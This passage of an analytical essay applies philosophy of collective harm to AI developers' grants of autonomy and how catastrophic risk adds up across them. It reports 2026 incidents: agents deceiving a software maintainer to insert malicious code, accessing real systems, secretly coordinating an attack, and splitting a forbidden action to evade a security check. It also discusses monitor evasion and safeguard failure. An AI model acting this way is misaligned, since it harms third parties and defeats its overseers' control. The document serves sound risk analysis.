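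If the developer knows there will be between 30 and 49 other grants, with each number equally likely, making one more replaces a 1 in 20 chance of 30 grants in total with a 1 in 20 chance of 50. The developer then has to ask whether taking seven weeks to regain control is much worse than taking one month, which is easier to answer than whether 31 days is worse than 30.

Unlike the discomfort machine, the AI systems also do some good. The developer could therefore reject Endpoints by arguing that the country is better off with all 100 grants than with none, but it would then be defending the whole series. It could also say that neighbouring stages are on a par, because one permission may speed up hospital work while making staff less able to do it themselves. Carlson and colleagues doubt that parity applies to drops of water, because options on a par usually differ in more than one respect.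 Autonomy grants often differ in several respects, so No Threshold is more plausible for them than for pain. But if the stages are on a par, a hundred steps, each no worse than the last, could still leave the country much worse off, and the developer can no longer rely on Permissible to defend any single step.

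## How catastrophic risk adds up over many grants of autonomy

Given any two precise probabilities, either they are equal or one is higher. This holds even if two stages in a series of autonomy grants can be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal in value. So when the harm is an increased probability of catastrophe, we can add up the grants' effects without deciding whether pain can worsen unnoticed or where a vague word stops applying.

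Let *R*₀ be the probability of catastrophe with no grants in force, *R*₁ the probability with only the first, and so on up to *R*₁₀₀. Then

*R*₁₀₀ − *R*₀ = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*₁₀₀ − *R*₉₉).

When the changes are added up, every probability between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave the last probability minus the first. At least one change must be at least as large as the average, because if all 100 were smaller, their sum would be less than the total.

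The hypothetical series of 100 grants raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, from 0.1% to 1.1%, which adds 100,000 expected deaths. The average grant therefore adds 0.01 points, or 1,000 expected deaths, and at least one grant adds that much or more. If ten of the grants each lowered the risk by 0.02 points, the other ninety would have to raise it by 1.2 points in total.

Kagan's argument also gave 1,000 expected deaths per grant, but only for a developer who has no idea which grant is the threshold. The average per grant would still be 1,000 deaths even if the developer knew exactly what every grant added.

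A developer can check its estimates for single grants of autonomy by adding them up. If it judges that each of its 100 grants adds at most 0.001 points to the risk, it must also accept that all 100 together add at most 0.1 points. If it can't defend that total, at least one of the 100 judgments is unsupported, even if nobody can tell which.

All the probabilities have to rest on the same evidence. A developer might estimate the risk at 0.5% in March and 0.4% in June, with ten new grants in between. The grants could still have added risk if the developer learned something reassuring about its systems in the meantime. To measure the grants' effect on risk, the developer has to estimate at one time how likely a catastrophe would be if it stopped after the first grant, after the second, and so on.

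Estimating each grant's risk in isolation and adding up the results does not give the correct total risk. If each of 100 permissions independently had a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe by a separate route, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, whereas addition gives 100%. If each chance were 0.01%, the correct figure would be about 0.995%, and addition gives 1%. The error hardly matters when the risks are small and unrelated, but it matters a great deal when permissions work together.

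### Cutting the same rise into smaller grants

If the developer divides the same increase in autonomy into 10,000 grants, the average grant adds 0.0001 percentage points of risk. That is one chance in a million, or 10 expected deaths. With a million grants, the average falls to a tenth of an expected death. The total is 100,000 expected deaths in every case.

Any limit on the risk of single grants is therefore easy to get around. A review board that approves every grant expected to cause fewer than 100 deaths would reject the average grant in the series of 100, but it would approve all of the same changes if the developer split them into 10,000 equal grants. A limit on the whole series would lead to the same decision however the developer divided it.

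This can happen without anyone dividing the grants on purpose. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of AI agents that work alongside one another, points out that organizations give agents permissions by role and seldom change them, but the agents' assignments may change every hour. One permission can therefore cover thousands of assignments. The total risk is the same whether we count the permission as one large grant or each assignment as a tiny one.

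### Three curves with the same total

The risk could rise evenly, by 0.01 points with each grant. It could accelerate, with the first *k* grants together adding (*k*/100)² points, for example. Or a single grant, such as grant 60, could add the whole point. The table shows the expected deaths that particular grants add in each case.

| | Even | Accelerating | Single jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
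| Grant 37 | 1,000 | 730 | 0 |
| Grant 60 | 1,000 | 1,190 | 100,000 |
| Grant 100 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 0 |
| All 100 grants | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

However accurately a developer measures the risk added by its first 36 grants, that measurement is a good guide to the remaining 64 only on the even curve. On the accelerating curve, the first 36 grants add an average of 360 expected deaths each, and the remaining 64 add an average of 1,360. With a jump at grant 60, the first 36 add none, and the remaining 64 add an average of about 1,560.

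The curve also affects where the developer should stop. Suppose that every grant saves 800 lives, perhaps by speeding up medical research. The whole series saves 80,000 lives and loses 100,000, so making no grants is better than making all of them on any of the curves. On the even curve, no grant is worth making. On the accelerating curve, the first 40 are worth making, because grant 40 loses 790 lives and grant 41 loses 810. Stopping there saves 32,000 lives and loses 16,000. With the single jump, the developer should stop after grant 59, having saved 47,200 lives and lost none.

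In practice, the developer won't know which curve it is on. If it thinks all three are equally likely and has no idea where a jump would come, it should count 910 expected deaths against grant 37, the average of the figures for the three curves (1,000, 730 and 1,000).

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Risk can accelerate because permissions combine. Suppose that giving an AI system either internet access or credentials alone adds nothing to the probability of catastrophe, but giving it both adds one percentage point. Whichever permission the developer grants second adds all of the risk, as with the permissions to read private files and to send messages.

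A developer could measure these permissions in three ways. Testing each by itself gives zero for both, which misses the danger. Removing each one while the other stays in force gives one point for both, which counts the danger twice. Adding them in the order the developer grants them gives zero for the first and one point for the second. Only this last method always gives the right total, but how it divides that total between the permissions depends on the order.

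An experiment on AI agents found an interaction of this kind. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models routine work in a simulated environment, such as sorting email and preparing a software release. In some runs, the agent could take an action that its instructions did not authorize. In some, a summary replaced the earlier conversation and left out the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. Agents on long tasks need summaries because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took an unauthorized action that had an actual effect, with 300 runs in each cell.

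| | Rules kept | Rules left out |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorized action possible | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorized action possible | 9.33% | 55% |

A longer unattended run makes a summary more likely, and a new tool makes more actions possible. If a reviewer tested the tool only in short sessions, and tested long sessions only without the tool, the results could be 9% and 0%. Neither would suggest a result of 55% for long sessions with the tool.

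The danger also depended on a third decision, which was whether to keep the rules in the summary. In ten more kinds of work, agents under pressure to finish took unauthorized actions in 62% of runs when the summary left out the rules, and in none when the full rules stayed in view. On four of these tasks, Ying and colleagues also tried a summary that kept the rules, and again no agent broke them. So a developer might be able to allow both the long run and the new tool at little extra risk if its summaries kept the rules. But the harms in the experiment were things like deleted messages and unapproved purchases, and nobody knows whether the risk of catastrophe depends on these decisions in the same way.

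Combinations like these can be hard to find by inspecting permissions separately. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to coding assistants. Of 1,520 skills from one online registry, 651 passed an automated check for dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and the same check flagged 22% of the pairs. A human audit of 200 matches suggested that only about 18% were real risks, but that would still leave thousands of risky pairs made up of skills that had each passed the check.

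Whether an agent used a dangerous combination depended largely on the model. In one set of trials, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence every time, while Sonnet 4.6 refused. Upgrading the model may therefore change the risk of permissions that the developer approved long before. The skills don't seem to have made the models more willing, since they complied most often when no skills were installed.

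The number of pairs grows faster than the number of permissions. A hundred permissions form 4,950 pairs. The second permission adds one of these, and the hundredth adds 99. If every pair added the same risk, each would account for about 20 expected deaths. The 37th permission would then add about 730 expected deaths and the hundredth about 2,000, which almost exactly matches the accelerating curve.

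According to *Feature Attribution*, course notes for Harvard CS 1360, a situation in game theory is supermodular if a newcomer's contribution never shrinks as the group it joins grows. If the risk from permissions is supermodular, the risk a permission adds when tested alone is the least it will add in any combination. But permissions can also overlap. A second internet connection may add hardly any risk once the first is in place, so testing it alone would overstate the risk it adds.

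### Dividing the risk with the Shapley value

It seems arbitrary to assign all the risk to the credentials just because the developer granted them second. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in a 1953 paper, avoids this. The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* defines it as what a player adds on joining a group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Internet access and the credentials each add nothing if granted first and one point if granted second, so each has a Shapley value of half a point.

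For larger numbers of permissions, *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations* gives the general formula. Let *v*(*S*) be the risk with the set of permissions *S* in force. With *p* permissions in all, the share of permission *j* is the sum, over every set *S* of the others, of

|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! × (*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)).

Here |*S*| is the number of permissions in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the permissions in *S* come before *j*. The shares add up to the total rise, permissions that play the same role get equal shares, and a permission that never changes the risk gets zero. These properties make the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide responsibility between, say, two teams that each approved one of the permissions.

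The average risk a permission adds, taken over every order in which the permissions could be granted, is a poor guide to whether to grant or withdraw it. Suppose internet access combined with either or both of two sets of credentials adds one point of risk, and no other combination adds any. The three permissions can be granted in six orders. Internet access completes the dangerous combination in four of them, and each set of credentials does so in one, so the averages are two-thirds of a point for internet access and one-sixth for each set of credentials. But once all three have been granted, withdrawing internet access removes the whole point, while withdrawing one set of credentials removes none of it.

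| Permission | Shapley value | Fall in risk if the developer withdraws only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 2/3 of a point | 1 point |
| First credentials | 1/6 of a point | 0 |
| Second credentials | 1/6 of a point | 0 |

One sixth of a point is about 16,700 expected deaths. Withdrawing one set of credentials would prevent none of them, because the other set would remain. Withdrawing internet access would remove all the risk, which is more than the share the Shapley value assigns to it. The Shapley value averages over orders and combinations that may be irrelevant to the developer's actual situation. Someone deciding on the next step has to compare the risk with and without it, given the permissions already in force and those likely to follow.

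The essay *Shapley values* (2019) recommends Shapley values over such comparisons for measuring people's impact. In its example, if a charity had never existed, another organization would have done the same work. The charity made no difference by the usual comparison, but its Shapley value is half of the good done. Shapley values are attractive for assigning credit, because otherwise neither organization might get any. But for making decisions, they have the same fault as the equal shares that Parfit rejected.

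### Imprecise probabilities

No developer knows its risk as precisely as 0.1% or 1.1%. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such estimates depend on data that may be scarce or unreliable for unprecedented events. A developer might reasonably give only a range, saying that the series of grants adds between 0.2 and 3 percentage points of risk. The average grant then adds between 200 and 3,000 expected deaths, and the same calculation works for any estimate in the range.

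Imprecision causes trouble when the developer judges grants separately. Suppose it makes two grants and has two expert analyses that it trusts equally. On one analysis, the first grant adds one percentage point of risk and the second adds none. On the other, it is the reverse. The range for each grant runs from zero to one point, so the developer can accurately say of each that it may add nothing. But if it assumes zero for both, it combines the lower figure from each analysis into a total of zero, even though both analyses put the total at one point.

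The developer could still deny that the series as a whole adds any risk. If its estimated range for the total risk includes zero, the argument from the sum doesn't show that any grant is dangerous. But being unable to measure the risk doesn't justify claiming that it is zero.

### Grants that lead to other grants

A grant of autonomy may make later grants more likely, and calculating its risk as if the developer stopped there leaves out this effect. Suppose the developer would never give credentials to a system without internet access, but expects to be 40% likely to give them to a system that has it. Granting internet access would not change the risk if the developer granted nothing further. Because the developer may go on to grant credentials, granting internet access raises the expected risk by 40% of one point, or 40,000 expected deaths.

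If the developer then grants the credentials, its forecast rises by the remaining 0.6 points, and the two changes still add up to one. But when it decides whether to grant them, it should count the full point against doing so, because refusing would bring the risk back to where it started. The forecast rises by less than a point only because it already allowed for the chance that the developer would grant them.

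A developer that has firmly ruled out granting the credentials need not count any risk from them against granting internet access. But it needs some reason to think the rule will last, especially if a different team will make the decision a year later.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a grant of autonomy that became riskier without any new decision. AISI gave models open internet access during its hacking tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable and could do more with the same access.

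### Catastrophes with no clear beginning

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilization or permanently cripple it. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system causes the disaster abruptly. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left people distrustful and economies fragile. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, and markets, public order and international cooperation fail one after another.

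The probabilities in the sum make sense for such a process even if nobody could say when the catastrophe began. We can ask how likely it is that civilization will have collapsed beyond recovery by the end of 2050, with a given number of grants in force. We can ask this whether the collapse takes a day or twenty years. "Beyond recovery" may be vague, so the developer may have to choose a more exact description, as it would for loss of control.

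A simple model shows how each grant of autonomy can add a definite amount to the risk of collapse by weakening society slightly. Suppose society will face one large shock, whose size is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10,000. With no grants, it survives any shock up to 9,990, so the probability of collapse is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Each grant reduces the largest survivable shock by one. After 100 grants, society survives only shocks up to 9,890, and the probability of collapse is 110 in 10,000, or 1.1%. Each grant has added 0.01 percentage points, although none causes the shock and society may look healthy until the shock arrives.

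In reality, moderate shocks are probably more common than huge ones. Each further loss of resilience would then expose society to a more common size of shock, so the risk curve would accelerate. Kasirzadeh also expects the disruptions to make one another worse, which would also tend to accelerate the curve. But she allows for partial recoveries, during which the risk might fall, and says that researchers still have to build and test models of how these effects interact. Her account gives reasons to suspect an accelerating curve but gives no estimate of how steep it is.

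Anyone who looks only for the trigger will blame the cyberattack, much as a reviewer blames the second permission. The earlier disruptions also add to the total harm, even if the collapse never comes, because people can lose their savings or their privacy. Some of these disruptions may come from other developers' systems, so a single company can't measure the whole curve from its own records.

### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

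In July 2026, AISI found that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. It had run the test 122 times, with seven models in two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

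Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs. This would fit the view that the risk of a permission depends on which model has it. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also switched off some of the models' safety filters, and said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

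Two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six of them. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Nobody had decided to grant this access, so it wouldn't appear in a list of the developer's decisions.

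Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the risk of leaving internet access open, because the review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and Anthropic doesn't report how many had both an open connection and a task that gave the model a reason to use it. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real, while an older one continued. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

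In a third incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone. This suggests that the risk from running many agents can be larger than one agent's risk multiplied by their number. However, METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, and it described those tools as often unreliable. It also had no matching test with fewer agents or without the shared channel.

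Longer runs may also raise the risk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it got past a security check by splitting a forbidden action into parts that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and restored it in limited form after adding a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. We can't tell from this account how much of the behavior was due to the longer runs, because the model changed at the same time.

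These incidents show that such permissions can lead to harm outside the test, but not how much risk the permissions added. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from a single level of internet access, and measuring the effect of access requires at least two. AISI could repeat the test with the same models and tasks but allow access only to an approved list of sites. If unsanctioned actions became much rarer, that would be evidence that moving from the list to the open internet makes them more likely. It wouldn't show how that effect depends on the models' other permissions.

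Studies that make no such comparison can't fill the gap. *Permitted but Unauthorized* keeps the agents' permissions fixed throughout. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and that more reasoning effort made no significant difference. But reasoning effort is not a permission, and risk can stay flat as one factor increases while rising steeply with another. Ying and colleagues varied what the agents could do, and found a steep rise when the agents had also lost sight of the rules.

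A permission might cause many small accidents without opening any route to mass death, so even an accurate curve for unauthorized actions would not measure the risk of catastrophe.

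## When one step carries far less than the average risk

In the made-up series of 100 autonomy grants, the average grant adds 1,000 expected deaths, but a developer may have good reason to think the grant it is considering adds far fewer. Kagan's calculation gives every act the average because it treats all positions relative to the threshold as equally likely. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that people usually know more about their position than that.

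### A business with slack in it

In Budolfson's example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. They cost so little to make that he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although for years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbour buys the leftovers at close to cost and burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would cross a threshold.

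By Kagan's reasoning, a buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so each purchase adds one shirt on average. But a buyer who knows Richard's sales figures can see that sales this month will almost certainly not total exactly 18,001. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect of buying a shirt is essentially zero.

How close the expected effect is to zero depends on unlikely events. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, making one more purchase decisive, is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of that purchase is about 0.00000006 shirts. Now add a 1% chance of a craze that lifts sales to between 16,001 and 21,000, with every total equally likely. The chance of being the decisive buyer rises to about 1 in 500,000, and the expected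 effect rises to 0.01 shirts. That is still a hundredth of the average, but more than 150,000 times the effect without the craze. Almost all the risk inside a buffer can therefore come from events that have never happened before.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers feed their cattle less when conditions get worse. He argues that the reliability of the slack matters more than its size. Similarly, a voter's chance of deciding a large election is almost zero if she has very reliable information that one candidate is ahead, even by a modest margin.

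But slack is not always a good sign. Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately raise and waste so many extra animals that no single customer can affect how many they raise. If only expected consequences matter, the farmers' extra cruelty makes their customers' purchases harmless. Similarly, a developer whose systems already had everything they needed to cause a catastrophe could accurately report that one more permission changed nothing.

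### What a buyer would have to know

Hedden accepts that someone who knows all this about Richard's business can buy a shirt without expecting to affect production, but he doubts that shoppers know nearly as much about the chicken business. Buffers move thresholds farther apart without removing them, so a buyer is less likely to cross one but does more harm by crossing it.

Budolfson denies that these two effects balance. He argues that if one purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would breed hardly any extra cattle, because many already raise as many as they can afford. Hedden replies that this is true only in the short term, because lower profits leave ranchers with less money the next year and may lead some to switch to sheep.

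A buyer needs detailed evidence about where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy to know that she is far from a threshold. Knowing only that buffers exist is not enough. Hedden thinks even industry experts could not locate the thresholds for chickens, so the ordinary shopper's purchase is still wrong on expected-value grounds. An act is not wrong on those grounds if the person knows she is nowhere near a threshold. For example, things would go badly if nobody produced food, but Hedden may produce none because he knows enough other people do.

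Chappell argues in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that Budolfson's argument depends on consumption being predictable, and that a social movement against factory farming makes it less predictable. People considering giving up meat for moral reasons have some reason to expect that others may soon do the same.

Hedden allows in a footnote that someone who knows neither the thresholds nor the number of buyers could still know that they are far apart, if whoever runs the system keeps them apart on purpose. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act independently. But an AI developer controls how much autonomy it grants and many of its own safeguards, which makes it more like Richard than like his customers. It can therefore sometimes know that a grant of autonomy lies well inside a buffer.

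### Far below average and still too much

A risk can be far below average and still matter. Nye's *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* cites an estimate that the average American voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, while a voter in Wyoming has a 1 in 30 billion chance. Nye imagines a candidate whose climate policy would save 326 million lives. A vote for her in Wyoming is 500 times less likely than average to decide the election, but it still saves about 0.011 lives in expectation, or 317 days of one person's life. The number of lives is debatable, but the same calculation works with smaller numbers. A grant of autonomy with a five-hundredth of the average risk in the series of 100 would add two expected deaths, a large harm compared with the benefit of saving users a few clicks.

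Nye also defends the average against Nefsky's objection that some harms have no sharp thresholds. There may be many acceptable ways to say how much worse each of a torture machine's thousand steps makes the pain, but on all of them the steps add up to the same total harm. A torturer who is equally likely to cause any of the steps therefore does a thousandth of that harm in expectation. This answers the worry about vagueness, but it assumes equal chances, which Budolfson disputes.

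When acts have unequal chances of changing the outcome, an act's circumstances matter more than its share of the total. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) describes someone who can help to organize a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers, and there is a 50% chance that a childcare bill will pass, in which case three other workers will come forward. If it fails, none of them will. The night shift needs four organizers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join her. On either shift, she would be one of four organizers in an effort with an even chance of success. But she is certain to make no difference on the day shift, because either three others will organize without her or none will, while on the night shift there is a 50% chance that the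 effort will succeed only because she joined.

### Nefsky's two dilemmas

Nefsky doubts that expected value can explain what is wrong with acts like these. In a survey that Chappell quotes, she argues that an individual usually has either a tiny chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. She cites Budolfson's buffers as a problem for expected value in the first kind of case. For the second, she imagines a thousand torturers with one victim. Each adds a fifth of a barely perceptible pain and gets a pleasant massage in return. The massage seems to outweigh the pain, so expected value appears to justify what each torturer does.

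Chappell replies that even a tiny pain can outweigh a massage if it lasts long enough. If each massage does outweigh the pain that goes with it, then the thousand massages must together outweigh the victim's agony. Many people will still object to torturing one person so that a thousand can enjoy themselves, but they are objecting to adding up small pleasures across people. The same issue arises if a developer weighs small conveniences for millions of users against a risk of mass death, and dividing the decision into separate grants of autonomy doesn't resolve it.

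Nefsky presents a different dilemma in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*. Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and often flies abroad. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure. Judged by expected value, either both drives are wrong or neither is. Saying neither is wrong excuses Lavish every Sunday, but saying both are wrong seems too harsh on Green. Nefsky prefers an obligation to keep one's total emissions low enough.

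Nye and colleagues respond that whether an act counts as wrong may depend on whether it deserves blame. Green could then have had more reason to stay at home than to drive, yet have done nothing wrong by driving. This is plausible for a hike, but less reassuring for a developer that wants to know what it has most reason to do. The developer could instead follow Nefsky and limit the total risk added by its whole series of grants, but it would still need to estimate the risk of each grant to know how much of the limit remained.

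### What could serve as a buffer for a developer

Tested containment is a buffer if the system can't reach anything dangerous even when it tries. The best evidence would come from tests in which skilled attackers and capable models try to break out with the new permission turned on. A description of the intended setup isn't enough, because a misconfiguration can leave internet access open, as it did in Anthropic's hacking tests.

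Giving an AI a new permission is less risky if the developer can revoke it before harm can develop. Timed drills could show whether the developer can do this, provided they involve staff who have come to depend on the system. Revoking a permission in ten minutes helps if the danger takes days to build up, but it can't undo the leak of a secret or stop a copy of the model that is already running elsewhere.

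Independent monitoring is a buffer if it catches dangerous actions that the other safeguards let through. Developers can measure this by planting such actions. When Anthropic did this, its classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. That rate gives useful protection against a single mistake. But if a system made ten dangerous attempts, and the classifier stopped each with the same independent probability, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got through.

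The safeguards also have to fail independently. If three of them each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a million. If an AI agent also has a one in a thousand chance of obtaining an administrator's password that lets it switch off all three, the risk is about a thousand times higher, although each safeguard may still look good when the developer tests it alone.

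Richard's customers also aren't trying to bring sales to exactly 18,001, whereas an AI agent blocked by a restriction may search for a way around it, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Months of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence of a buffer against a system looking for gaps.

Grants can also use up a buffer. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, Chappell describes the "chunky fallacy" of claiming that a system doesn't respond to small changes, even though it responds to large ones and enough small changes make a large one. Suppose a developer's reviewers have time for 40 more alerts a day, and each new grant produces one alert a day. The reviewers can still read every alert after the first 40 grants, but the 41st leaves one unread each day. The earliest grants were well within the buffer when the developer made them, but they used up review time that the later ones needed.

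### What the remaining grants must carry

If the whole series adds 100,000 expected deaths and grant 37 adds only 10, the other 99 must add 99,990, or 1,010 each on average. If the developer can show that 90 of the grants add 10 each, the remaining ten must add an average of 9,910.

A test showing that containment holds with all 100 grants in force would also be a reason to lower the risk estimate for the whole series. Evidence that grant 37 only lets a system rename files on an isolated machine doesn't reduce the danger from the other grants. A developer that cites its safeguards should therefore say whether they make the whole series safer or only the grant in question.

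### Sixty grants without an accident

Developers may also point to their record of safe grants. The developer in the earlier example sees a 50% chance that one of its 100 grants will cause an immediate and obvious disaster. We can represent this with 200 equally likely lottery tickets, of which 100 are marked "no threshold" and the other 100 each name a different grant. Each safe grant eliminates the ticket that names it.

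After 60 safe grants, 140 tickets remain, and 40 of them name a grant the developer has not yet made. The chance that a threshold lies ahead has fallen from 50% to 40/140, or about 29%. But the chance that the next grant is the threshold has risen from 1/200, or 0.5%, to 1/140, or about 0.7%.

Under a different starting assumption, each safe grant lowers the risk from the next one instead of raising it. Suppose every grant has the same chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, but the developer doesn't know what that chance is. Each safe grant is evidence that the chance is low. If the developer's initial uncertainty follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199, which favours low chances over high ones, the risk from the first grant is again 1/200. After *s* safe grants, the risk from the next one is 1/(200 + *s*), compared with 1/(200 − *s*) in the ticket example.

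| Safe grants so far | Risk from the next grant if one grant may be a threshold | Risk from the next grant if all share an unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 60 | 0.71% | 0.38% |
| 99 | 0.99% | 0.33% |

A safe record is reassuring if a developer gives the same permission to one team after another, because each grant is a fresh trial of much the same thing. It is less reassuring if each grant adds a new power to the ones before, because the developer may be approaching a limit. Chappell's "first-increment fallacy" is the mistake of generalizing from the first step in a series when that step is not representative. A developer makes this mistake if it starts with its safest permissions and then cites their record in favour of the riskier ones.

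Both calculations also assume that the developer would notice a disaster at once. Suppose instead that it would notice crossing a threshold only one time in ten. After 60 grants with no sign of trouble, there is about a 28% chance that it has already crossed the threshold and a 21% chance that the threshold lies ahead. The chance that the series contains a threshold has fallen only from 50% to just under 49%.

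Even with perfect detection, a clean record reveals little about the risk of very rare disasters. If each of the 60 grants had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the developer would still have a 99.4% chance of a clean record, compared with 100% if the grants carried no risk.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A developer might admit that granting an AI a little more autonomy carries some risk, but argue that the risk is small enough to ignore. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended the more general view that a rational person may treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero.

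Some people argue for ignoring the tiniest chances because of the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, because ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes keep adding to it, but no sensible person would pay everything she owns to play. Ignoring the tiniest chances explains why. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, which Buffon thought such a man disregards.

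That is also what the average grant adds in the series of 100. But a rule for ignoring improbable outcomes doesn't justify ignoring the risk the grant adds. If the risk rises evenly, grant 37 raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.46% to 0.47%, and both figures are more than 40 times Buffon's cut-off. The difference between them is small, but the catastrophe is too probable to ignore with or without the grant.

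The developer would need a different rule, one that lets it ignore any sufficiently improbable situation in which its own grant would be decisive. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object to ignoring small risks because many ignored risks can add up to a large one. Suppose the developer divides the same series into 200 equal grants, each adding a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. Using Buffon's cut-off, it could ignore the risk from every grant and approve all 200 for a trivial convenience. Together they would add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, a hundred times the cut-off. If someone offered the developer the same 200 grants as one package, it would have to count the risk.

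The developer could instead apply the cut-off to its whole series. It would get the right answer here, but it could no longer use the cut-off to excuse a single grant. It would also have to decide what belongs in the series, since a company can start a new one with every product or every year. Deciding what counts as one outcome raises a similar difficulty. A 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years averages about 1 in 365,000 per day, so someone who counted a catastrophe on each day as a separate outcome could ignore them all.

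A much lower cut-off would avoid some of these results. Smith and Monton's proposal is most attractive for extremely small chances, such as the chance that a stranger is telling the truth when he promises you a vast fortune tomorrow in exchange for your wallet. Few people would consider the risk from a major grant of autonomy that small, and Parfit's nuclear engineer has to take one-in-a-million chances seriously. But even with a very low cut-off, ignored risks can add up if there are enough of them.

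Petra Kosonen raises the same problem for groups, where each member may face a probability small enough to ignore even though the group does not. If many companies each add a risk just below the cut-off, they can all follow the rule while their combined risk is far above the cut-off. Applying the cut-off to each company's whole series of grants would not prevent this, because no company's series includes its rivals' grants.

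## Whether it matters that a competitor would take the same step

A developer can admit that granting an AI a particular form of autonomy is dangerous and still argue that withholding it would achieve nothing, because a competitor would soon release the same feature. This excuse of pre-emption applies equally to large and small grants of autonomy.

### When someone else would do it anyway

Venkatesh points out that Kagan's method doesn't help with the case of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research. There is a clear threshold, since the research goes ahead only if somebody takes the job. But another chemist will take it if George refuses, so the expected harm of his accepting is zero, however deadly the weapons are.

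That result holds only if the other chemist is certain to take the job. If the research would cause 1,000 expected deaths and there is a 10% chance that nobody else would take the job, George adds 100 expected deaths by accepting. Venkatesh notes that the other chemist might also pursue more dangerous research than George would. If that chemist's work would cause 1,200 expected deaths, refusing leads to 1,080 expected deaths (90% of 1,200), so George saves 80 lives in expectation by accepting. But if the chance of a replacement is 80%, refusing leads to 960 expected deaths, 40 fewer than accepting. George may also need the salary, which would make it hard for him to estimate these numbers impartially.

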